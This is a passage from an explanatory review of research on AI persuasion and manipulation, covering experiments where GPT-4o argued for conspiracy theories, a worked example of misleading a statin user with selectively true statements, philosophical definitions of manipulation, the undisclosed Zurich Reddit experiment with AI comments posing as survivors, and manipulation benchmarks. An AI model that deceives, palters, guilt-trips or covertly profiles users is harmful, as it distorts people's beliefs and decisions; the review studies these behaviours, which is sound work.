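Most of the effect on political opinions fades. In the Levers study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the experiments with human experts, researchers followed up with 2,782 participants after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The extra donations to Save the Children had also disappeared about four and a half months later, when researchers offered people a new bonus.

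Belief in conspiracy theories, by contrast, barely rose again in the two months after the original debunking dialogues. This may be because a person who learns that steel weakens well below its melting point has little reason to stop believing it, while someone persuaded about immigration will keep hearing arguments from the other side. No experiment has directly compared how long the two effects last, and none has tested whether repeated conversations sustain a political effect.

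People also differ widely in how much they are persuaded, which an average doesn't show. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their view after every message from GPT-5. Of the 84 people they grouped by pattern, 44 barely changed their views. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early on, then moved partly back before the conversation ended. The sample is small, but it suggests that an average shift of 10 points can come from half the people shifting by 20 and the rest hardly at all.

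Some experiments have found no advantage from conversation. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes research in which tailored messages and interactive chats changed attitudes no more than one generic message did. The result for tailoring hardly conflicts with the Levers study, which found a gain of 0.43 points, far too small for most experiments to detect. The results for conversation conflict more seriously. The Levers study deserves more weight because it is much larger, but the benefit of a dialogue may depend on how the model uses it. In the research PsyPost describes, chats that used motivational interviewing, which draws out people's own reasons for change, often did worst. Drawing out people's views also worked poorly in the Levers study.

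The biggest uncertainty is whether people would have these conversations without being paid. Few voters want to spend nine minutes arguing about housing policy with a campaign's chatbot, and those who do may already agree with the campaign. Researchers have little direct evidence on how much this matters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to guess how much of a video's 16-point effect in a survey would remain a day after people saw it as an unskippable YouTube ad. If a tenth remained, the effect would be 1.6 points.

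*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers focus too much on how far a message moves each person and too little on how many people see it. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 4 points and an advertisement moves them by 1, roughly the ratio in the American election. If 20,000 people finish the conversation and 2 million see the advertisement, the advertisement has 25 times the total effect.

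Campaigns may get closer to that number by text message. Some reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. But if both sides do it, part of the effect will cancel out. People may also become warier as they come to see chatbots as partisan. When DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT favoured the party they opposed, its persuasive effect fell by more than a quarter.

General-purpose assistants already have the audience that a campaign's chatbot lacks, and some of their users ask them about politics. These assistants don't normally have instructions to promote a candidate, so the effects in these experiments don't describe ordinary use. But the experiments do give some idea of how much influence a developer could have if it made its assistant take a side.

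## Does a language model persuade less well when it must be accurate?

A rule against false claims would limit that influence only if false positions are hard to defend with true statements. In politics, each side usually has plenty of facts to cite, which may be why telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive in the Levers study. Most conspiracy theories have much less evidence to support them, so they provide a better test.

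Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran such a test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The July 2026 version reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans.

### Arguing for and against the same kinds of theory

Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for and against it. They rated how likely it was to be true on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept those who rated it between 25 and 75. A model then argued for the theory with a randomly chosen half of them and against it with the other half. Participants could each send up to ten messages, and they rated the theory again afterwards.

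The 2024 debunking study recruited believers, who would have made this comparison unfair because they can move much further down the scale than up. Someone who starts at 50 can move equally far either way.

The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The table shows how far average belief moved in the direction the model argued for, and how an automated fact-checker rated the accuracy of the model's claims from 0 to 100.

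| Version of GPT-4o | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | Accuracy of claims for the theory | Accuracy of claims against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, lying allowed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Standard, lying allowed | 11.9 | 12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 90 | 91 |

When lying was an option, GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. OpenAI's standard safeguards did little to prevent this.

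These experiments had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, so the figures may include some drift that the conversations didn't cause. But drift should affect both groups alike. If everyone's rating would have fallen by 1 point anyway, the real effects in the top row would be a rise of 14.6 points and a fall of 11.1, and the gap between the groups would still be 25.7 points.

Although the averages were similar, the effects varied between people. Debunking produced more very large changes of mind, perhaps because some theories have one decisive rebuttal. It worked less well, relative to arguing for the theory, on people already inclined to believe conspiracy theories in general. Arguing for a theory also slightly raised that general inclination, and arguing against one slightly lowered it.

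### Why confidence matters

Recruiting unsure people makes the comparison fair, but it may also hide an advantage of arguing for the truth. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with one correct answer. Participants then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model, that argued for either the correct answer or the wrong one.

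Arguments for the correct answer were more persuasive only when participants were very confident in their own answer. The advantage was about 1 point among people who started at 50% confidence and about 17 points among those who started at 90%. One plausible reason is that people who are confident and right often know why they are right, so a false argument is less likely to persuade them.

If conspiracy theories work the same way, a model could mislead an undecided person as easily as it could inform them, but would struggle to talk a confident sceptic into a theory. This is a guess, because a physics puzzle is very different from a suspicion about the government. Jones and colleagues also didn't assign confidence at random, so the questions people felt sure about may have differed in other ways from the questions they felt unsure about.

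*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which explanations designed to mislead could persuade people more than accurate ones.

### What the accuracy instruction changed

In the third experiment, researchers used the system prompt to instruct GPT-4o to persuade as strongly as it could without lying or inventing evidence. This instruction cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6 but barely affected debunking.

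Part of the reduction came from conversations in which GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory as instructed. A second language model judged that this happened about 15% of the time, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average in those conversations. The researchers read 60 of them and found that GPT-4o often began by supporting the theory and ended up arguing against it as it set out accurate facts.

The overall average was a rise of 4.6 points, so the other 85% of conversations must have raised belief by about 8 points (0.85 × 7.9 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.6). This means a little over half of the reduction came from weaker persuasion and the rest from the model changing sides. The split is approximate, partly because GPT-4o may have changed sides mainly on the theories that were hardest to defend.

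The researchers also made the comparison using only the theories that the model would argue both for and against. For these, debunking was 3.2 points stronger than arguing for the theory (plausible range 0.2 to 6.1). Truth therefore had an advantage when the model had to be accurate, but the advantage could have been very small for theories the model would still argue for.

GPT-4o made far fewer false claims when told not to make them, so it must have been able to avoid many of them without the instruction. Running out of accurate facts therefore can't be the only cause of the false claims, though Rand suspects it is a problem for models pushed to supply many facts.

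But an instruction can't remove errors that the model can't recognise. Full Fact found that several models gave misinformation about false claims that the charity had already fact-checked. The instruction also protects people only if whoever writes the system prompt includes it. Someone running a propaganda campaign would leave it out, so a developer would have to build the same restraint into the model through post-training. The experiment tested only a prompt, on one model that is now old.

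### Misleading people with true statements

Some of the effect remained when the model was instructed to be accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues think this is partly because the model turned to paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies the ways models deceive, calls this "pragmatic distortion" and distinguishes it from fabrication (producing false content) and omission (leaving out relevant information).

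Suppose someone instructs an assistant to turn the statin user against the drug using only accurate claims. It could write these four sentences:

| What the assistant writes | Is it true? | What the user also needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| "About 90 in 100 people like you would fare the same over five years without a statin." | Yes | The other 10 avoid a heart attack, stroke or similar event |
| "Statins can make muscle break down, which can be fatal." | Yes | This happens to about 1 person in 10,000 over five years |
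| "Some people get diabetes sooner because of a statin." | Yes | Most of them were already close to the threshold |
| "The leaflet lists dozens of other side effects, including depression and memory trouble." | Yes | Trials found no clear sign that statins cause most of them |

A fact-checker who took the sentences one at a time would pass all four. But a user who read them together could easily come to the false conclusion that statins do more harm than good after a heart attack. The assistant never states that conclusion, so checking each sentence would not catch it.

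The third experiment shows the same weakness. Claims supporting the theories scored 90 for accuracy and claims opposing them scored 91, although the two sets of conversations pushed people in opposite directions. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory raised belief by 8.2 points.

Language models produced these scores. One split the replies into separate claims, and another looked up each claim online. The checker may have passed some false claims, so paltering might not explain everything that remained. But even perfect ratings of individual claims would miss paltering, because they don't measure what the claims suggest together or what the model left out. Whether misleading people this way always counts as manipulation is a separate question.

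### Testing the overall impression

A better test would start with the question the user is trying to answer. In the statin example, researchers could ask people how many patients in 100 avoid a serious event because of the drug, how many it seriously harms, and whether it does more good than harm. One group would answer after reading the assistant's four sentences, another after reading a balanced summary, and a third after reading nothing about statins.

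If people who read the balanced summary said that about 10 patients benefit and fewer than 1 is seriously harmed, while people who read the four sentences said that 3 benefit and 20 are seriously harmed, the four sentences would have misled their readers. Researchers would need good evidence about the right answers, so the test would work better for statins than for last week's assassination attempt.

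The test should also include conspiracies that really happened, because otherwise a model could pass by defending the official account every time. In the Tuskegee study, for example, American health officials secretly left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A model that uses true statements to convince someone that this happened has informed them.

Running this test on every conversation would be too expensive, but a language model could check whole replies against a summary of the evidence and flag missing facts that would probably change a reader's conclusion. Before relying on it, researchers would have to compare its judgements with how those facts affect real readers.

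*Truth and Deception* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution about penalising every false statement during training. It analyses a speaker who is penalised separately for saying something literally untrue and for deceiving the listener. Raising the penalty for untruth makes the speaker's messages less slanted but also less informative, because a statement that isn't literally true can sometimes convey the important point better than one that is. For instance, "10 in 100" is easier to remember than an exact figure from a trial, but a very strict checker might mark it as false. The analysis isn't about training language models, so it shows only that penalties for false statements and for misleading people can have different effects.

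### Models that won't argue for a falsehood

In their fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2, all with their standard safeguards and with instructions that allowed them to lie. They found no consistent advantage for the truth across the models. GPT-5.2 was the exception, because it mostly argued against the theory even when instructed to argue for it.

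This result shows that GPT-5.2 rarely promoted conspiracy theories, but not how persuasive it would have been if it had. The same model debunked them effectively in *Just the Facts*, so it could change people's minds. It also behaved very differently from GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, which suggests that a developer can make a model much less willing to promote falsehoods. All four companies update their models often, so the comparison may not describe the models people use today.

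Audits of everyday answers don't measure whether a model will promote false claims when asked. The chatbots that Huo tested mostly debunked foreign propaganda, but nobody had instructed them to defend it. GPT-4o could do well on a test like that and still promote the same stories for anyone who asked.

Refusing also has drawbacks. A model that treated every accusation of a cover-up as false would have been wrong about Watergate. A teacher might reasonably want the strongest case for a false theory so that a class can refute it. The assistant could write that case and clearly label it as one side of the argument, which is quite different from secretly trying to convince someone that the theory is true.

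### What people believed, posted and thought of the model

After the model argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have misled them. The participants then talked to a model that had the full transcript and instructions to correct each false claim. By the end, they typically believed the theory less than they had before the experiment.

That is encouraging, but few people who are misled in ordinary life would get such a thorough correction. It came immediately, from a model that had a record of everything participants had been told, and after a notice that nearly gave away the right answer. Paltering would be harder to correct, because the model would have to supply missing context as well as identify false claims.

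Debunking had a bigger advantage when participants wrote mock social media posts. It improved the posts considerably, whereas arguing for the theory had little effect. People may hesitate to endorse a theory they only half believe in a post, even if a chatbot has just made it seem more likely. But participants' friends never saw these mock posts.

*Beyond Detection* (2025) gives some reason not to rely on that hesitation. It describes a fact-checking system in which several language models debate a claim. When the system wrongly labelled a false claim as true, people who read its explanation were more likely to believe the claim and more willing to share it. People may feel safer sharing a claim that a fact-checker has labelled true than one that a chatbot has argued for. They may also find it easier to say they would share a claim than to write a post about it.

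The evidence on how people felt about the two kinds of conversation is less consistent. A pooled analysis by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues favours the debunking model, but the individual GPT-4o experiments favour the model that argued for the theory. In the two experiments that allowed lying, participants rated that model as more informative and more collaborative, and thought its arguments were stronger. They considered it about as biased as the debunking model. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the model had argued for the theory. The accuracy instruction reduced some of these differences but did not reverse them.

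When researchers assign people at random within each experiment, combining the experiments shouldn't normally reverse a result they share. The pooled result might reflect a large difference in the fourth experiment or an error in how the ratings were coded. The separate results are safer to rely on for GPT-4o, and they suggest that a developer would not learn from users' ratings that its model was misleading people.

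Users may not notice for themselves either, unless something outside the conversation shows them the right answer. When Jones and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each conversation, participants went along 67% of the time with a model that had always been right and 21% of the time with one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that a model's record made no difference. People who discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot rarely get to check the answer afterwards.

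## When does persuasion become manipulation?

Checking an assistant's facts can't settle whether it has manipulated anyone, because true statements can mislead people and a false one can push someone towards a sensible choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses a hypothetical example in which Irving has given Tonya reasons to change her plans, without success. He could now charm her, exaggerate the drawbacks of her plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement, or threaten to sulk. Most people would call all of these tactics manipulative, but they work in very different ways. Exaggeration gives Tonya a false picture of her options, while sulking makes one of them more unpleasant.

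### Neighbouring forms of influence

| Form of influence | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject | An assistant sets out the benefits and harms of statins |
| Manipulation | Gets round or impairs the person's reasoning | An assistant says it will feel hurt if the user stops their statin |
| Deception | Causes a false belief | An assistant says statins have no side effects |
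| Coercion | Leaves the person no acceptable alternative | A relative threatens to throw the user out unless they take the tablets |
| Nudging | Changes how options appear without removing any | A pharmacy renews the prescription unless the user opts out |

These categories overlap. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats deception as a special case of manipulation, while other writers keep the two apart. Coercion is easier to separate, because a person who gives in to a threat usually understands what is happening and why.

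Nudging is the most disputed category. Patients are more likely to choose an operation if a surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate, although the two figures are equivalent. Similarly, an assistant describing statins can say that 10 patients in 100 avoid a serious event by taking them, or that 90 in 100 have the same outcome with or without them.

Some defenders of nudging argue that a surgeon has to present the figures somehow, so choosing the more effective way can't be manipulative. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into people, but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door. An assistant can often avoid the problem by giving both figures. When it can't, being open about how it presents them helps. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea of nudging with the economist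 Richard Thaler, argues in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2* (2025) that a convincing objection is less likely when a nudge has a legitimate aim, is fully transparent and faces public scrutiny.

### Getting round reason, or turning it against itself

One natural definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. An example would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without noticing the message, since they couldn't weigh the message or reject it. Real subliminal advertisements probably have little such power. This definition would explain why manipulation differs from rational persuasion and why it threatens autonomy.

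Taken literally, though, the definition excludes all of Irving's tactics, since Tonya still thinks about what to do when he exaggerates or sulks. But if it covered every non-rational influence, it would be too broad. Someone who dresses smartly for a job interview creates an impression that has little to do with how they will work, but few people would call that manipulation.

Other philosophers think that manipulators turn people's own reasoning against them. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, plants a handkerchief and lets Othello draw the wrong conclusion from it. Massimo Renzo, whose account the encyclopedia describes, holds that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons and make them respond badly. Renzo's account fits paltering well, but it requires a view about which reasons matter. If Tonya's plan is selfish and Irving gets her to overlook what she would gain from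 it, he may have made her reasoning worse by one standard and better by another.

### Faulty beliefs, feelings and attention

According to Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, emotions or attention fall short of an ideal. Ideally, beliefs are true, emotions suit the situation, and attention goes to whatever matters most for the choice.

This account is useful because it separates good appeals to emotion from bad ones. Making someone afraid of a real danger brings their feelings closer to the facts, and making them terrified of a trivial one does the opposite. The account also explains how someone can manipulate people with accurate statements. An assistant that talks only about rare muscle damage draws the statin user's attention away from the much more likely benefit.

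Philosophers disagree about whether the persuader's own view determines what counts as a faulty belief or emotion. In Noggle's original account it does, so someone who sincerely believes that statins are poison and builds a chatbot to frighten people off them may not be manipulating anyone. Others apply an objective standard, by which the chatbot's users end up with a badly misplaced fear whatever its builder thinks.

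Nagging is a harder case for Noggle's account. When a teenager asks for a phone forty times and the parent finally buys one to get some peace, the parent believes nothing false and knows what the teenager is doing. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to cover such pressure, arguing that it works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake. That fits a parent who still thinks the phone is a bad idea, but it fits less well if a quiet evening really is worth giving in for.

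### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Someone who knows that another person is trying to sway them can allow for it, argue back or leave. If the influence is hidden, they may think a decision is entirely their own when someone else has partly made it. Susser and colleagues consider this harm to autonomy deeper than any economic loss, and it explains why manipulation can be wrong even when it does people no other harm. The account also fits assistants, since their users normally can't see the system prompt.

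But some manipulation is obvious. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, because he knows she will feel guilty. She cancels. Mike's influence is easy to see. A defender of Susser and colleagues could reply that Janice saw what Mike was doing, so the decision was still hers, even if she made it for a bad reason. That is a fair point about Janice's responsibility, but they still lack a good description of what Mike did.

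Klenk also objects that this definition makes manipulation depend on the victim. Under it, if a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer notices, the salesman hasn't manipulated anyone, although he behaved just as he would have with a less alert customer. The definition could also encourage companies to tell users to be more careful instead of changing their products. Counting attempts at hidden influence as manipulation would meet this objection, but the definition still wouldn't cover Mike.

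### Careless influence and unreflective choice

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, but doesn't care whether the method reveals any reasons the person has to do so. The manipulator may still believe that good reasons exist. Health campaigners who try 50 slogans and keep the most effective one, without caring whether it helps anyone understand the risk, would be manipulating people even if their advice were excellent. Manipulation in this sense can be hidden or open, and it doesn't require malice.

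Klenk's account also covers parents who distract a toddler from a biscuit, and perhaps people who wear a smart suit to an interview. He accepts a broad definition because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, but this makes "manipulation" less useful as a criticism. The account may also not cover Mike, although Klenk thinks it does. Mike believes Janice ought to feel guilty about worrying her parents, so he might say he was showing her a real reason to stay at home.

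*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2016) calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Such influence fails to respect their autonomy and dignity, and may lead them to serve the manipulator's welfare instead of their own. The word "sufficiently" lets the standard vary with the stakes. For example, a reminder to take today's tablet needs to prompt much less thought than advice to stop taking the drug permanently.

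But plenty of harmless influence, such as cheerful music at a party, involves no reflection. Klenk objects that Sunstein's definition relies on an unstated theory of which influences are appropriate. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) instead describes manipulation as influence that doesn't respect the capacity for reflective choice. This fits the party example better, since playing music disrespects nobody, but "respect" also needs explaining.

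Perhaps no single definition will work. Shlomo Cohen, another philosopher the encyclopedia discusses, thinks manipulation has a cluster of typical features, such as exploiting a weakness or concealing what is going on, but that none of them is essential. Barnhill suggests that identifying the particular feature that seems wrong is more useful for many practical purposes. This is good advice for developers, because a specific criticism such as "it exaggerates the danger" is easier to act on than "it is manipulative".

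### Can a language model manipulate without meaning to?

People can manipulate others without a conscious plan. In an example from the philosopher Kate Manne, Joan sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, which seems to be her aim, though she doesn't realise it. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough for manipulation that someone aims to get their way and is reckless about how they do it.

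People disagree about whether language models have intentions. If they don't, one could say that manipulation needs no intention, that machines can't manipulate, or that they do so only in a looser sense. Another option is to look for carelessness in how the system works or how someone designed it.

Suppose a user tries to leave a companion chatbot and it replies, "I'll be so lonely without you." Nobody at the company wrote that line, but if the system prompt told the model to keep people talking by any means, the company's design is manipulative and the model is its tool. Instructions do seem to affect how models persuade. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.2's tactics changed under both harmful and benign system prompts, though in conversations with simulated users. But if nobody asked for anything like the line about loneliness, someone who examined only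 the design would find no manipulation, even though the user would feel just as guilty.

If post-training rewarded long conversations, the model may have learned to express loneliness because doing so keeps people talking. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) point out in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that manipulation can emerge from such processes without any malicious instruction, which makes its source harder for users to recognise. Sycophancy can arise in the same way.

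The Levers study is a clear example of careless incentives. Its reward model picked replies by how far they were likely to change someone's opinion, regardless of whether they gave good reasons. By Klenk's standard, this selection process was careless even when it picked a factual and sensible reply. But incentives alone don't always show whether a chatbot is manipulative. A reward for long conversations could also produce a more interesting chatbot, and outsiders seldom know exactly what a company rewarded.

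A third approach is to look only at the effects on users. If people who wanted to leave stayed because the model's message made them feel guilty, the message impaired their choice, regardless of how the model came to produce it. This avoids arguments about machine minds and secret training methods. But this approach can't distinguish manipulation from an honest answer that a user misunderstood, and it doesn't count manipulative attempts that fail.

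Training incentives seem to be the best guide to whether a model is likely to manipulate users, because they affect its behavior even if nobody planned for it to manipulate. Showing that users are worse off still requires evidence of the model's effects on them, and evidence about how the model was designed matters most for deciding whom to blame.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

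El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google, distinguish process harm, which manipulation does to someone's decision-making, from outcome harm, which follows from the decision. Suppose an assistant frightens the statin user with an invented risk, and the user keeps taking the tablets and avoids a heart attack. The outcome is good, but the assistant has still impaired the user's ability to decide.

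Rational persuasion can also cause harm. Someone might give sound reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal without knowing the child is allergic to an ingredient. El-Sayed and colleagues think this involves outcome harm but no process harm.

They focus on the process partly because outcomes vary so much between people. Advice to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. A developer usually can't find out what happened to each user, but it can check whether the assistant shamed them into counting. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that a model that uses more manipulative tactics doesn't consistently change more minds, so harm from the process and harm from the outcome need separate measurements.

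The division is not clear-cut. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that rational persuasion does no process harm, but Tsai's example of a father who overwhelms his daughter with career statistics suggests that accurate reasons can also intrude on someone's thinking. El-Sayed and colleagues also report a wide consensus that manipulation harms people in itself, but some philosophers disagree. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices, and that courtship would be impossible without some of it. Cohen thinks that much manipulation is harmless and makes social interaction easier.

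A more moderate view is that manipulation usually counts against an action, but other considerations can outweigh it. Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a guilt trip to stop her. He may have done the right thing, but a way that didn't manipulate her would have been better. An assistant can nearly always find such a way, because it can give its reasons immediately and with almost no effort.

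### Seven hard cases

The table applies the accounts to an assistant trying to change a user's mind. The column on reason uses the version in which manipulators subvert people's reasoning, and the column on faulty mental states includes Noggle's later work.

| Case | Subverts reason? | Causes a faulty mental state? | Hidden? | Careless about reasons? | Fails to engage reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
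| More facts than the user can check | Yes, if the volume overwhelms them | If they become surer than the evidence allows | The facts are open, but the tactic may not be | Yes, if the aim is only to win | Yes, if they have no chance to think |
| Selected truths | Yes | Yes | Yes, the omissions are | Usually | Yes, since they weigh a distorted picture |
| Warmth used to win acceptance | If liking replaces evidence | If they trust the assistant too much | If they don't see its purpose | Usually | Partly |
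| An argument tailored to the user's values | No, if it is sound | No, if it is sound | If they don't know about the tailoring | No, if it reveals a real reason | No |
| Repeated pressing after a refusal | If it works by wearing them down | If they give in against their better judgement | No | Yes, if it adds no new reason | Often |
| Fear that fits the facts | No | No | No | No, if it conveys the danger | No, if they can still think |
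| A true belief produced by non-rational means | Yes | The belief is true, but their grounds for it are poor | Often | Yes | Yes |

The clearest case is paltering, or misleading someone with selected truths, which is manipulation by nearly any standard when it is used to win them over. Almost no standard counts an appeal to fear as manipulation if the fear fits the facts. If the statin user writes that they have had crushing chest pain for 20 minutes and plan to sleep it off, the assistant should say that this could be a heart attack and that they should call an ambulance now. A calmer message would give a less accurate impression of the danger.

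A large number of facts is harder to judge because each one may be relevant. El-Sayed and colleagues say that technical arguments a listener can't understand are manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. The AI that out-argued elite debaters averaged 37 claims per conversation, and the same reasoning applies to that many claims if the listener has no time to check them. A user who asks for a long briefing and reads it over a weekend does have time. The assistant can reduce the problem by starting with the two or three most important facts and saying how to check them.

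A model can harmlessly use warmth to make a correction easier to hear, but warmth is suspect when the model relies on it instead of evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues also see a risk of deception, because a friendly manner can suggest feelings that they believe AI systems don't have. A model can be courteous without suggesting that it has feelings.

Tailoring an argument to the listener can be acceptable. Telling a busy traveller that the train is faster, and an environmentalist that it produces less carbon, gives each person a reason that matters to them. Knowledge about a person becomes dangerous when an assistant uses it to exploit a weakness, for instance by sending frightening messages to someone prone to anxiety. The political theorist Keith Dowding would also require persuaders to appeal only to reasons they accept themselves. That seems too strict, because a doctor with no religion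 can properly reassure a patient that their church permits a treatment.

Pressing someone after a refusal can be wrong without being manipulative. The encyclopedia describes a person who keeps offering rational arguments to someone who has made it clear that the arguments are unwelcome, which is excessive but doesn't seem manipulative. But the persuader is nagging if the repetition works by exhausting the listener, because the arguments then hardly matter.

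Suppose an assistant convinces the statin user that the drug works by saying that an actor they admire takes it. The user now believes something true, but has no good answer if they later see a video of another actor who stopped taking it. Someone who knows the trial results is much better able to keep the belief for as long as the evidence supports it.

### The frightening reply again

The frightening reply told the statin user that they would certainly have another heart attack and die, asked them to picture their family finding them, and demanded a promise. It is manipulative by Noggle's standard because its certainty is false and the fear it provokes is out of proportion to a risk that the drug reduces by about 10 in 100. It also fails Klenk's standard, because it doesn't show the user how much the drug would help, and Sunstein's, because it pushes for a promise before the user has had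 time to think.

The answer is uncertain only under the hidden-influence account, because the user can easily tell that the assistant is trying to scare them but probably can't tell that it has invented the certainty.

The reply would still have problems without the false claim. "You could have another heart attack, and it could kill you" is true, and a person deciding whether to stop a statin should take it seriously, but they can't tell how seriously without the figures. The scene with the family adds distress but no information about the drug. The demand for a promise pressures the person whether or not the facts are right.

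### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran an undisclosed experiment on Reddit's debate forum r/ChangeMyView. They posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that looked like ordinary members. In some comments the model posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts.

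The people who replied to these comments didn't know that they were talking to a machine, that they were in an experiment, or that a model had profiled them. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. In one prompt to the model, the researchers falsely wrote that the users had given informed consent. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it.

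The researchers said they read every comment before posting it, to check that it wasn't harmful, and that the experiment would not have been realistic if people had known about it. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After an outcry, the university warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The team's draft reported that the AI comments changed people's views three to six times as often as human ones.

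The experiment is an especially clear case of hidden influence. It also gave people faulty beliefs, which mattered most when the model claimed personal experience. On a forum like this, "I went through this myself" is a form of evidence, so a model that poses as a survivor is giving people fake evidence. A sound argument about tax posted under a false name would mislead people much less.

On Klenk's account, whether the comments were manipulative depends on how the researchers chose their methods. They were comparing ways of changing people's views, and whether a comment revealed good reasons seems to have been incidental. Their checks showed some care about harm, but not about reasons. Sunstein's standard gives a more mixed result. The posters had come to deliberate, and many probably thought hard about the arguments, but they couldn't reflect on whether to trust the speaker or whether to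 take part.

The posters had agreed to hear opposing arguments and accepted the risk of changing their minds, but only from people who meant to argue honestly. If Ballot and colleagues are right that people are easier to persuade when they think they are debating a human, the disguise may have helped change minds on Reddit, though Boissin and colleagues found no such difference. The value of realistic research might be a reason to override people's right to know, but it doesn't remove the process harm. The researchers could have run a less intrusive experiment by recruiting people who had agreed to take part in research.

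### Tests for everyday use

A useful test is whether the influence still works when it is disclosed. Evidence seems to pass this test much better than tricks do. Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. During the conversation, an interface showed some of them the model's tactics and hidden incentives and explained how these might affect them. The beliefs of this group moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people who saw no warnings. By contrast, debunking dialogues worked almost as well when Costello and colleagues warned people that the model would try to change their minds.

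The comparison isn't exact, because Smith and colleagues disclosed far more than an intention to persuade. Everyone in their experiment also talked to a manipulative model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same warnings would weaken honest advice. They could well weaken it, as warnings about political bias weakened ChatGPT's corrections in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. Disclosure can therefore make legitimate persuasion fail, and it can also leave manipulation intact, since Janice knew what her father was doing.

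Another test is whether the method would work equally well for a false claim, as flattery and false urgency would. Showing someone the full trial results should work better for a true claim, at least if they can understand and check them. But clear writing also helps true and false claims alike, and that is no reason to avoid it. The test is therefore more useful for identifying which parts of a message carry evidence than for deciding which parts are manipulative.

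Another useful test is whether the assistant would accept the user's refusal. This catches nagging, guilt trips and demands for promises, but it misses the selective use of true facts, which can mislead a user who is entirely free to say no.

Another possible test is whether people would approve of the influence once they understood it, but approval doesn't reliably separate persuasion from manipulation. Tonya might later thank Irving for the guilt trip that kept her away from her abusive partner, while someone else might resent a fair argument that led them to give up a treasured belief. Approval is least informative when manipulation has gone furthest, because a user whom a chatbot has taught to distrust their own judgement may approve of whatever it does next.

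## How is manipulation by language models measured, and what has been found?

Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of manipulation, and developers can't read every conversation to check for it. Evaluators therefore count manipulative cues, which are recognisable devices in a message, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Many also measure whether people's beliefs or behaviour change. Akbulut and colleagues call the rate of cues the model's propensity and the change in beliefs or behaviour its efficacy. An assistant could score high on one and low on the other. For example, it might try to frighten everyone who mentions statins but convince none of them. It might also mislead many people by leaving out one fact, which a list of cues would miss.

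### Four methods

A developer who wants to know whether its assistant would use guilt or fear on the statin user can most easily run a scripted benchmark, which sends the same prepared messages to many models and grades the replies. DarkBench, for example, tests for flattery, attempts to keep users talking, and other tricks. Scripted benchmarks make models easy to compare, but they can miss manipulation that starts only when a user objects.

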